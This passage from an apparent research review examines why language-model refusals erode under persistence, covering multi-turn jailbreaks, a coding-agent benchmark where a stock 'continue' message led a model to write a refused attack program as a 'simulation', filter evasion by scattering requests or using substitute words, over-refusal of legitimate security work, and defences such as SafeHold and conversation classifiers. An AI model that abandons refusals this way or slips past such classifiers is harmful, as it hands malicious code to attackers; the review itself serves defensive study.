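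Each run was a complete attack with new messages that responded to the model, so this result doesn't prove that repetition explains multi-turn jailbreaks. The comparison also had no group in which the program sent the plain request the same number of times, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the conversation and how much from having several chances. Such a group matters because, in the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, 50 tries at a plain request nearly matched the best jailbreak. However, they tested single messages to an older model, so the size of the effect may be quite different here.

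The success rates also combine conversations that included a refusal with those that didn't. Three of the five methods change their approach when the model refuses, so the programs must detect refusals as they run. Publishing what followed each refusal would take little extra work and would make tests like these useful as evidence about persistence.

### Coding agents and JAWS-Bench

An agent can write a program to disk, run it, read the error messages and try again, so its mistakes can do harm more directly than a chatbot's. *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces JAWS-Bench, which tests whether agents refuse malicious work in three settings. In the first, the agent starts in an empty folder and receives one of 182 written requests. In the second, the folder holds a single file, an unfinished malicious program that the agent has to complete (100 tasks). In the third,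 the agent gets a project of several files with one function removed (180 tasks).

The researchers judged the results in four stages. A language model decided whether the agent had complied and then whether its output was harmful. Software then checked the code for syntax errors, and a separate agent tried to run it in an isolated environment. A file counted at each stage only if it had passed all the earlier ones. The averages below cover six models running in OpenHands, an open-source agent.

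| Starting point | Complied | Harmful | No syntax errors | Ran to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | 27.2% |
| One unfinished file | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Unfinished project | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

The change was greatest for models that had been fairly cautious. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of requests in an empty folder, 98% with one file and 97% with a project. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding code, which they say makes the job look like routine completion. This explanation is plausible and consistent with RMCBench's lower refusal rate for existing code, but the settings differ in other ways. With code already present, the agent has to write one missing piece instead of a whole program. The judge also applies a different rule, counting any completion of a malicious project as harmful even if the added piece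 would be innocent elsewhere.

Refusal and inability are also hard to separate in these figures. The judge counted an unfilled gap in the file as a refusal, although the agent may have tried and failed to fill it. In about half of the single-file runs, at least one attempt to edit the file failed for technical reasons, and in 11% of runs the agent never recovered. These failures help explain why so few of those programs ran, and they make the weaker models appear more cautious than they were.

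The wording of the request mattered even in an empty folder. On average across seven models, the agents produced harmful code for 45% of requests that named the kind of attack and 71% of requests that described what the program should do without using a suspicious term. The wording may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups contain different requests. As in MOCHA, the refusal rate was lower without any praise or repeated asking.

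Saha and colleagues then sent the openly worded requests to the same seven models without an agent. The average attack success rate was 31% without the agent and 45% with it. The paper reports a 1.6-fold increase, which is the average of the seven models' individual ratios. The rate was higher with the agent for six models, and more than doubled for two of them. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 34% without the agent to 15% with it, apparently because it often asked for clarification and nobody was there to answer.

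The explanation from Saha and colleagues makes this benchmark the most relevant to persistence after a refusal. OpenHands ran without human supervision, and when the model refused, the software sent a stock message telling it to continue however it thought suitable and not to ask a person for help. In the run they publish, the model first declined to write an attack program. After the stock message, it decided to offer educational material instead, then wrote a "simulation" that the judge counted as a successful jailbreak.

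The stock message follows an explicit refusal and contains no praise, new purpose or smaller request, so the model reframed the request itself. Persistence may therefore require very little from the user, or no user at all. An agent designed to keep working until it finishes will continue after a refusal unless its developers tell it to stop there.

There is little evidence that this is a general cause. Saha and colleagues found the pattern by reading the agents' records, but they don't count how many refusals the stock message did and didn't reverse. Their published example comes from GPT-4.1, the one model that produced less harmful code inside the agent. Unlike the plain model, the agent also has its own standing instructions and tools, and it can take up to 100 steps on a task, which gives it many more chances to comply. Running the same agent with the stock message switched off, so that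 the first refusal ends the task, would show how much of the increase comes from being told to continue.

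## Why a refusal may not last

The stock message that followed refusals in JAWS-Bench contained no praise, yet in the published run the model then wrote the program it had refused to write. At least five explanations could explain this kind of reversal. Two of the comparisons proposed earlier, with neutral repetition and with a fresh start, would help distinguish them.

| Explanation | Neutral repetition instead of encouragement | New conversation instead of neutral repetition |
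|---|---|---|
| Sampling variation: each attempt is another random draw | No change | No change |
| Conflict between training to help and training to refuse | Little change, because praise makes the request no safer | No firm prediction |
| Sycophancy learned from human approval | Compliance falls | Compliance falls again, because a repeat still shows what the user wants |
| Consistency with the conversation so far | No change | Compliance rises if the first reply was a full refusal and falls if it was partial help |
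| Safety training that covers first replies better than later turns | No change | Compliance falls |

More than one explanation may be right, and the mixture may differ between models. Only sycophancy clearly predicts that kind words themselves make a model more likely to comply. Under the other four explanations, a model could abandon its refusal without them.

### Another attempt as another draw

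If a user who asks again gets a different answer by luck, praise appears to work only because it prompts another reply.

Chance affects whether a model refuses some requests, as Larsen showed by repeating prompts. Jordan found the same in commercial models while preparing the door-in-the-face experiment. Jordan sent thousands of prompts once to each of six models, then sent every refused prompt outside the most harmful group back to the same model four more times, each time in a new conversation. Depending on the model, 9 to 144 prompts drew both refusals and other answers. These were a minority of the roughly 4,500 refusals Jordan retested.

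In models that reason before answering, chance differences in the reasoning may decide whether the model refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) focuses on prompts for which the outcome varied between runs of reasoning but was nearly always the same when the model answered repeatedly from one completed run. To find the sentences that determined the outcome, the researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from that point. For prompts like these, asking again gives the model a chance to reason differently.

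Sampling can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the earlier conversation would make no difference, but in Jordan's experiment the same small request had very different success rates depending on what came before it.

### Training to help and training to refuse

Developers train chat models both to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests, and a single request can trigger both tendencies. If the two are nearly balanced, a small change in the input could reverse a refusal. A claim of permission makes the request look less harmful, and a smaller request reduces the harm the output could do. Praise does neither, so it should work about as well as a neutral message, unless it also acts as a stronger instruction to continue.

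Jordan's results fit this account in one respect. Models labelled each request by whether a complete answer would provide something usable, such as a script, or only an opinion or explanation. In a further test on six models, asking for less after a refusal helped only when the request was for an opinion or explanation, and then only in some model families. The potential for harm in the answer therefore seems to limit what a follow-up can achieve.

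Jordan also cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues (not the WildChat team), which found that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, as we would expect if a second tendency had outweighed the tendency to refuse.

This explanation can fit almost any result, because whatever the model does, someone can conclude afterwards that the stronger tendency prevailed. To test it, researchers would have to measure both tendencies before the model replies.

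### Agreement learned from approval

Because raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, post-training can teach a model to go along with the user. If that is why models comply after first refusing, an encouraging follow-up should get them to comply more often than a neutral one.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, made almost exactly this comparison, though with wrong answers and disputed opinions instead of harmful code. They asked eight models 200 questions and then pressed each model over three further turns to accept a particular answer. In one condition, the user only repeated the push. In the other twelve, the user began with a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority, or an emotion, such as joy or despair, and then used the same words. After plain repetition, the models had adopted the user's answer by the last turn in 15.0% of conversations.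 They adopted it slightly less often after the fallacies and emotional openings.

This is evidence against a special effect of tone, but it doesn't rule out sycophancy. The plain version still showed which answer the user wanted, as does a repeated request for code. A model trained to please might respond to that wish however the user expresses it. The emotional openings are also only a rough stand-in for praise. In the 2026 persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues, praise raised compliance a little, but it came with the first request, before any refusal.

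Whether models gave in depended far more on what the user asked them to accept than on the user's tone. Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and removed one factor at a time. Removing the type of task reduced the fit by 0.485 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.139 for the choice of language model and 0.009 for the style of pressure. Models gave up well-known facts in only 1.3% of conversations. They endorsed one side of a contested policy, which their training discourages, in 13.1%, and a user's personal choice, which it does not discourage, in 77.0%.

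Models also gave in more often when they could not check the user's claim. On the hardest logic puzzles, they adopted the user's wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle, and in 3.5% when they could. When Yang and colleagues gave two of the models the maximum amount of reasoning, those models stopped giving in on these puzzles. More reasoning may not help with requests for code, because a model cannot work out by reasoning whether a user owns the server they want to test. This may be one reason unsupported claims of permission worked so often in the Talos logs.

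### Consistency with earlier messages

A language model produces text that is likely to follow the earlier text, including its own replies. Another refusal is a natural continuation of a flat refusal, but if the model declined to write the finished program and still supplied an outline, the natural continuation may be more of the program. If this explanation is right, the tone of the follow-up is unimportant, and much depends on how completely the model refused the first time.

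Jordan interprets the door-in-the-face results this way, arguing that a smaller request can obtain only what the refusal did not rule out. A model that refused to rank every institution and insult anyone who disagreed has not necessarily refused to name one institution. But if it refused to discuss the subject at all, naming one would contradict that refusal.

Experiments cited by Jordan support the general idea. When Wei and colleagues (2023) inserted examples of refusals into a model's input, attacks succeeded less often. Because the researchers added the examples themselves, this is stronger evidence than the link Singhania and colleagues observed between a first refusal and later ones. Many examples of compliance make attacks succeed more often.

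A larger but weaker body of evidence comes from *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University. They analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations with 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The best predictor of an undesirable reply was the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (1 means no effect). An undesirable user message immediately before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. The number of earlier messages made no detectable difference (1.04).

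Johnson and Huo's claim that this ordering rules out some conversations simply staying on a bad subject seems too strong. A persistent subject would produce the same ordering, because a whole conversation is a better guide to its subject than any single message. The users also selected themselves by reporting harm, and the data concern delusions and distress rather than code.

Jordan's harmless opening question lowered compliance by an average of 17.8 percentage points across the nine models, so consistency can't simply mean that any earlier help leads to more help.

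### Safety training and later turns

Developers may train refusals mostly on single messages, which would leave models less reliable at refusing later in a conversation. If so, any extra turn would make the model more likely to comply, whether it contained praise, a repeated request or an unrelated remark.

MOCHA's results are consistent with this, since models refused less often when a malicious task was split across several messages. But splitting the task also made each message look more innocent. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that in gradually escalating conversations, a model's internal activity moved towards the pattern for harmless text, and that a defence built on single messages did not generalise to them.

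The evidence that a refusal may not last is weaker when the harmful request stays in plain view. Besides Jordan's harmless opening question, there is a rough comparison in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026). It measured how often eight models refused tasks from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, first in a single turn and then over many turns. The two refusal rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points, with four models refusing more in the longer test and four refusing less. The instructions and tools also differed between the tests, so the researchers don't treat this as a controlled comparison.

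Refusals can become more common as a conversation continues. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 30 scenarios, each with 20 consecutive safe prompts. When the models had the earlier exchanges in context, they refused more and complied fully less often in later turns. The researchers attribute this to accumulated departures from the expected conversation. These were mistaken refusals of harmless requests, but they show that later turns don't weaken every kind of refusal.

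Safety training may also act mainly on the first few words of each reply. Jordan cites evidence for this, and the paper on a defence called SafeHold reports that harmful content can follow an opening refusal.

### Measurements inside models

Two explanations can predict the same compliance rate but differ on what happens inside the model. As a model reads a conversation, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers compare the activations for requests that a model refuses with those for requests it answers, and look for a consistent difference, called a direction. They can then measure how strongly the activations for a new conversation point in that direction before the model starts its reply.

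Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing one such direction from each of 13 open chat models stopped them refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates that result. It examined 11 groups of refusals and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over ability or missing information. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect: it gave fewer harmful answers but refused more harmless requests. The researchers conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features that shape their style.

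For a persistent user, the important measurement is how the refusal signal changes between turns. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports a small test of this, using a detector built to respond to refusal-related activity. The detector responded to 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and 89.5% of the same requests sent after a harmless exchange about a related topic. The extra turn barely weakened the signal, which counts against the idea that models are badly trained for anything beyond a first reply. However, the test included no refusal or encouragement, and longer conversations might have a larger effect.

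In reasoning models, a refusal may depend partly on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) altered the activations of such models to suppress refusal and let them write fresh reasoning, after which they complied with 94% of requests. When that reasoning was kept but the activations were no longer altered, compliance fell to 48%, so both the activations and the written reasoning influenced the answer. If a chat service discards a model's reasoning after each turn, some of what supported the first refusal may be missing when the user asks again. This is only an inference from the result, as the paper did not study follow-up requests.

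No published study appears to have tracked these signals from a real refusal, through an encouraging message, to the next reply. Such a study could distinguish between several of the explanations. If sampling is responsible, the refusal signal should be about as strong on the second attempt as on the first, even when the model complies. If sycophancy is responsible, the signal should be weaker after praise than after neutral repetition. If the cause is poor coverage of later turns, it should be weaker after any message. If consistency is the main influence, a full refusal should strengthen the signal. Researchers can take these measurements only in models whose internal workings they can access, so outsiders cannot study most of the leading commercial systems this way.

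### The George Washington University model

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo also proposed a formula for when a model's output will turn from desirable to undesirable. The journal *Patterns* published the paper on 8 October 2026, and news reports described the formula as a way to predict when a chatbot will "go rogue".

The formula concerns attention, the operation that sets how much weight each earlier word has when a model generates the next one. A model represents words and phrases as vectors, lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows. Johnson and Huo reduce the whole network to a single unit of attention. They sort its possible output into two groups, *B* for desirable and *D* for undesirable, and represent each group by the average vector of six sample phrases. At each step, the unit combines the conversation so far into one vector,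 which they call a compass needle, and produces content from whichever group aligns with it more strongly. They measure alignment by the dot product, which is larger when two arrows are longer or point in more similar directions.

If the conversation so far aligns better with *D*, the output is undesirable from the start. If it aligns better with *B*, the model begins with desirable content, and each new piece of that content joins the conversation and moves the needle. Usually this would make further desirable content more likely. But if *B* aligns more strongly with *D* than with itself, which is possible when the *D* arrow is longer, every desirable sentence brings the needle closer to a switch. The number of desirable items before the switch is

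*n = Σ w<sub>i</sub>(P<sub>i</sub>·B − P<sub>i</sub>·D) / [w<sub>B</sub>(B·D − B·B)]*

rounded up to a whole number. Each *P<sub>i</sub>* is an item in the conversation so far, and the weights *w* grow with an item's alignment to *B*. The top of the fraction is the lead that desirable content has at the start, and the bottom is how much of that lead each new desirable item uses up. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, inserting two remarks that lean towards *D* brings the switch after one item. By the same formula, remarks that lean equally far the other way delay it until after four.

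Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models from OpenAI, EleutherAI and Meta, with questions about whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether hurting people is fun. It correctly predicted whether the undesirable content would come immediately or later in 16 of 18 cases, or 15 of 16 if two cases near the boundary are left out. A rule that always predicted an immediate switch would have been right in 13 of the 18. As a separate check, Johnson and Huo classified the output both by its vectors and by the meaning of whole sentences. The two methods disagreed in two of the 18 cases. Both involved negation, as in "the Earth is not flat", where the words resemble the false claim but the meaning is the opposite.

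The follow-up paper added Pythia-12B, a larger EleutherAI model, bringing the total to 19 correct out of 21. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* gives this figure, while Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 out of 19, which excludes the cases near the boundary. Johnson and Huo also found switches with random sampling turned off, so the switches don't require chance. But these switches occurred within text that a model was already writing, not in answers to a user who had asked again.

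None of the tested models had the refusal training that current chat assistants receive, so there was no trained refusal to overturn. In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, said that the simplified model can't represent safety training and that the results don't provide significant support for its conclusions. Johnson replied that the tested models share their basic design with the leading systems. In the preprint of the *Patterns* paper, he and Huo accept that training could move the two groups far enough apart to prevent a switch in a particular case, but argue that it can't remove the competition between them. To support applying the formula to commercial chatbots, they compare it with published tests of ChatGPT and its rivals. These comparisons are qualitative because outsiders can't measure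 the vectors inside the products.

The model barely covers encouragement. An earlier version, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025), comes closest, arguing that "please" and "thank you" have a negligible effect. Polite words are unrelated to the subject, so their vectors align with neither group and add almost nothing to the formula. If the same is true of praise, a neutral message would work as well as an encouraging one. But Johnson and Huo deduced the effect of polite words from an assumption about where their vectors lie, and did not test it on chat models.

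The 2025 formula subtracts the number of desirable words already in the prompt, so if a switch is possible at all, earlier desirable content makes it happen sooner. If a refusal counts as desirable content, refusing once should therefore hasten the switch. The evidence from real conversations mostly suggests the opposite, with one refusal making another more likely on many models. Johnson and Huo don't apply their formula to refusals and may not intend it to cover them.

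### Tactics and mental states

Accounts of these conversations often use psychological language. In the title of Hart's article on the Mindgard case, researchers "gaslit" Claude, and Johnson told Nautilus that people get pushed to the edge in exactly the same way as the machine. "Flattery" accurately describes what a user typed, but calling the model "flattered" adds a claim about its mental state that its compliance doesn't establish. Even a line of reasoning such as "The user is trying to butter me up" shows only that the model produced a description of the tactic.

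Research on the door-in-the-face technique shows that knowing a tactic works doesn't tell us what the person feels. Psychologists have studied the technique in people for five decades and, as Jordan notes, still disagree about whether it works through guilt, a sense of obligation, the contrast between the two requests or something else. In language models, the same sequence of requests raised compliance on Claude Opus 5 and lowered it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An explanation in which the model feels obliged to meet the user halfway would also have to explain why only one of them does.

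Researchers can at least measure whether a model is "worn down," because if each identical request lowered its resistance, its rate of compliance would rise from one turn to the next.

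## Tests of defences

Developers can try to make refusals last by changing how they train the model, by running a separate check over the conversation, or by acting against the user's account. The table shows the effects we expect from each defence, based on how it works. Published tests cover only some of these predictions.

| Where the defence acts | Encouragement | Repeating the request | Reframing | Decomposition |
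|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Should stop it, because praise doesn't change the request | Lowers the chance of success per attempt, but attempts still add up | Stops some, because the model can't check a stated purpose | Should stop it only if training covers conversations whose purpose emerges gradually |
| Check on the whole conversation | Should stop it, because praise doesn't change the code | Should stop most of it, if similar replies get similar verdicts | Stops some, by comparing a new purpose with earlier messages | Should stop it within one conversation |
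| Action against the account | No direct effect | Limits attempts, including those in new conversations | Can reveal that one user has given conflicting purposes | Can connect parts requested in separate conversations |

### Training a model to finish its refusals

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A customer who supplies harmful examples can remove most of the model's refusals. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SafeHold, a defence against this, in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. SafeHold is not meant to stop people who argue with a model, but the study gives direct evidence of refusals that fail partway through.

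The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model, on 300 harmful examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. In 83 cases, it opened with a refusal and then produced harmful content, including 22 of the 32 cases where it had assigned a probability above 0.9 to opening with a refusal. In a related test on three models, harmful fine-tuning raised compliance to at least 97%, even though the models' activations still contained enough information for a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly.

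SafeHold adds two terms to the error that fine-tuning tries to minimise:

*L = L<sub>customer</sub> + 0.6 L<sub>anchor</sub> + 1.0 L<sub>path</sub>*

*L<sub>customer</sub>* is the usual error on the customer's examples. For the other terms, the provider prepares eight harmful prompts and a standard two-sentence refusal. *L<sub>anchor</sub>* measures how far the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply have moved from the original model's. *L<sub>path</sub>* is the average of −log *p* over the words of the standard refusal, where *p* is the probability of each word given the prompt and the refusal so far. *L<sub>path</sub>* therefore penalises a model that would start to refuse and then break off.

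The table gives averages for five open models. Attack success covers three benchmarks of harmful coding requests, over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts refused in full, and coding is the share of standard programming problems solved.

| Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
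| Anchor term only | 71.9% | 13.6% | 36.7% |
| Anchor term and first word of refusal | 61.7% | 4.9% | 41.7% |
| Complete refusal, no anchor term | 43.3% | 5.8% | 40.7% |
| SafeHold | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

With SafeHold, training on the whole refusal instead of only its first word cut the attack success rate from 61.7% to 23.1%, compared with 47.4% for the best of five competing defences. But SafeHold's results ranged from 6.2% to 44.9% depending on the model and benchmark, and they were sensitive to the weight given to the complete refusal. For one model, halving that weight raised the average attack success rate from 35% to 70%, and doubling it raised the rate to 59%. Tian and colleagues compared these weights on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, which may make the defence look better than it would on other benchmarks.

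The coding gain over the original models is also uncertain. The original Llama 3.1 8B solved 37.2% of the problems in this study, but Zhou and colleagues measured 65.2% on the same benchmark when they tested MOCHA. The lower score may reflect how the researchers ran the model, so the comparison with undefended fine-tuning is more reliable.

All of these tests concern a single reply. SafeHold trains the model to continue a refusal it has already begun, but nobody has tested whether this training still helps once the user has answered the refusal with a new message. It might help indirectly, because if models tend to stay consistent with their earlier messages, a follow-up has less to build on after a complete refusal than after one that turns into half a program. To find out, researchers would have to give defended and undefended models the same encouraging message after a refusal.

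### Training models to refuse malicious code

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with MOCHA, describes a training method that addresses malicious requests directly. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-32B to reason through written security rules before answering. They generated several answers to each training prompt and kept only those that passed automated checks. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a reply earned the full reward only if it passed every check. Models could earn this reward on secure-coding tasks by writing no code, since an empty answer contains no flaws, so the researchers cut the reward for refusing those tasks to 0.8. They also included ordinary security questions, and the model lost reward for refusing them.

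The tests of PurpCode-32B included 1,000 conversations from a competition run by Amazon, in which university teams attacked a smaller version of PurpCode over up to five turns. PurpCode-32B gave no malicious help in 98.2% of these conversations, compared with 91.8–96.4% for five other models. The attackers wrote their messages for the smaller model, so the test doesn't show how well PurpCode-32B resists someone who adapts to its replies.

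An attacking program that does adapt was more successful. PurpCode-32B resisted 99.8% of plain malicious requests but only 87.8% of this program's multi-turn attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 95.7% and 95.1%. Liu, Diwan and colleagues suggest that PurpCode's drop may be due to their reinforcement learning, which used only single-turn prompts. This fits the idea that safety training covers first replies better than later turns, but they didn't train a multi-turn version to check.

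In a controlled experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, training only slightly raised the share of safe answers in the competition conversations that sought malicious help, from 96.1% to 96.8%. On another set of malicious requests, the share of safe answers fell from 99.1% to 96.2%, which the researchers attribute to chance. The method's clearest gains were in avoiding accidental security flaws and in answering harmless questions. The share of harmless cybersecurity requests that the model answered rose from 90.1% to 97.9%, whereas SafeCoder, an earlier method for training models to write secure code, cut it to 26.3%. Of the model's scores on two sets of programming problems, one rose and the other fell, each by less than three points.

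Training on MOCHA's own data produced much larger gains in refusal. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models on 10,084 of its prompts, mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve programming ability. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Refused, mixed malware | Refused, logic bombs | Average coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% → 88.5% | 38.0% → 71.0% | 80.1 → 79.3 |
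| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.0% → 62.5% | 26.0% → 44.5% | 76.0 → 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 11.0% → 36.5% | 5.5% → 23.5% | 50.0 → 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% → 55.0% | 16.0% → 47.0% | 55.6 → 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 5.0% → 42.0% | 2.5% → 28.0% | 57.1 → 56.6 |

Across all nine models, refusals rose by about 25 percentage points. Coding scores fell by between 0.5 and 3.9 points for eight models and rose for Llama 3.1 8B. The logic-bomb results are encouraging because the training data contained no logic bombs. Refusals also rose by an average of about 20 points on four public collections. Adding an instruction to reject malicious requests was much less effective and lowered the average refusal rate of two models.

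Zhou and colleagues don't report the trained models' results separately for single messages and conversations. In their published examples, the trained model helps while a conversation looks harmless and refuses once its purpose is explicit. That is the right response to decomposition, but a few examples can't show how often it occurs. They also didn't check whether the trained models refused legitimate security requests more often.

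Even the best of these models complied with 11.5% of the mixed prompts. If every prompt had that chance of success on each try, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 46% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because some prompts would fail every time, but training alone doesn't remove the advantage of asking again.

### Classifiers that read the conversation

A separate classifier can block a reply even when the model complies. A single-message filter scores the user's message *q<sub>t</sub>* or the reply *r<sub>t</sub>* alone, while a conversation-level classifier uses both, along with the history *H<sub>t−1</sub>*. Suppose a user asks for spyware, is refused, and writes, "That was really helpful, carry on." The new message contains nothing to block, and the reply may be a piece of code that looks suspicious only because of the earlier request.

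Anthropic's first classifier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic tested it with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than code. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews such safeguards, reports that the system cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

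Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could get past separate filters for prompts and replies by scattering a request across harmless-looking text, or by having the model answer in substitute words that made sense only alongside the prompt. The researchers replaced the prompt filter with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then each new part of the reply in the context of the conversation.

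They later put a linear probe in front of it to reduce the amount of computing needed. A probe is a simple classifier that works on activations the model has already produced, so it adds almost no computing. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the separate model's.

The probe has to give a verdict while the model is still writing, but its training examples are labelled only as wholes. If an exchange starts innocently and ends badly, ordinary training would teach the probe to distrust the innocent part. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the error at each position *t* the weight

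*w<sub>t</sub> = exp(z<sub>t</sub>) / Σ exp(z<sub>s</sub>)*

where *z<sub>t</sub>* is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 pieces of text, and the sum covers all positions. The positions that look most harmful count most, so the probe can treat an innocent opening as innocent and still react later. This should suit conversations that escalate gradually.

| System | Computing cost, compared with first row | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic flagged |
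|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The evidence for large compute savings is strong, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the separate filters and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. At the separate filters' rate, we would expect about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two systems also guarded different Claude models. The result in the last row is based on one jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts.

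The definition of a serious jailbreak also limits what these results show about persistence. To qualify, a single method had to get the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Getting one answer by asking repeatedly would not count, although an attacker may want only one working program. Cunningham and colleagues don't report separate results for requests that follow a refusal.

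The probe-based system flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial. *Exstill* reports Anthropic's estimate of about 1% extra computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic. Monitoring of agents may need more computing. The same paper notes that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment, and describes the computing required as significant.

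A classifier with a low average false-alarm rate can still have a high rate for people whose work resembles misuse. In a hypothetical case where security workers sent 1% of requests and received all the false alarms from a similar classifier for malicious code, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% for them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. More varied training examples may help. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, adding examples from a written list of harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%, and early experiments suggested that adding topics the classifier had wrongly blocked reduced false alarms. For code, such a list could include malware analysis and repairing a compromised server.

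### Ending conversations and closing accounts

In August 2025 Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations in its chat apps when a user persists with harmful or abusive requests. Claude is meant to do this only after attempts to redirect the user have failed. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters. The user can't continue an ended conversation, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and retry from there.

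There appear to be no published figures on whether ending the conversation reduces harmful compliance. It should prevent very long arguments, but a persistent user can start again in a new conversation. An earlier refusal made some of the models in Jordan's experiment less likely to comply, so starting again without that refusal might help the user with such models. With other models, the user could lose concessions they were building on. A rule aimed at abuse might also miss polite pressure, such as the flattery in the Mindgard conversation.

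Closing an account affects all of the user's conversations, so it is better suited to someone who keeps starting new ones. The provider can also base the decision on evidence spread across conversations, such as one person claiming to own many unrelated servers. The main weakness is delay. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the Mexican intrusions only after about a month of attacks. The GAO's investigators had accounts suspended during their tests but still obtained usable information from every service.

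A ban by one company doesn't prevent a user from opening a new account or switching to another model. The Telegram operator in the Talos logs switched to an uncensored one. Anthropic's count of the accounts it banned for cyber-related violations doesn't show how many of the people behind them stopped. To measure the effect, the company would have to estimate how many returned under other accounts, which is difficult when they are trying to avoid detection.

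### The cost to security workers

Defenders of computer systems have to ask about the same techniques as attackers. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 single-turn requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

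Refusal rates were highest for some of the most urgent work: 43.8% for securing a system's settings, 34.3% for malware analysis and 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities. The models refused no requests for log analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. These figures count vague answers as well as outright refusals, and the models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

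The models refused requests that mentioned authorisation more often (21.8%) than those that didn't (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. The students who mentioned permission may also have been asking for more sensitive things. In the Talos logs, by contrast, a claim of permission was often enough to get the model to comply, but those logs were a selection of attackers' sessions with other systems.

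To separate the effect of claiming authorisation from that of the task itself, the researchers rewrote refused requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This shows that a legitimate user can benefit from rephrasing a request without adding any information, but it is weaker evidence that the claim caused the refusals. If the researchers resent only refused requests, as their description suggests, the rate could not have risen, and some requests might have succeeded on a second try even without the rewrite. Resending the refused requests unchanged, as a control, would settle this.

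Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous defensive agent may be unable to rephrase a refused request and could leave a system exposed while reporting that its work is done. Developers can make agents retry automatically, as the software in JAWS-Bench did, but the same feature helps an agent continue with malicious work. People defending a system during an attack have little time to try different wordings, while an attacker can use a model that doesn't refuse.

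### Stricter memory of past refusals

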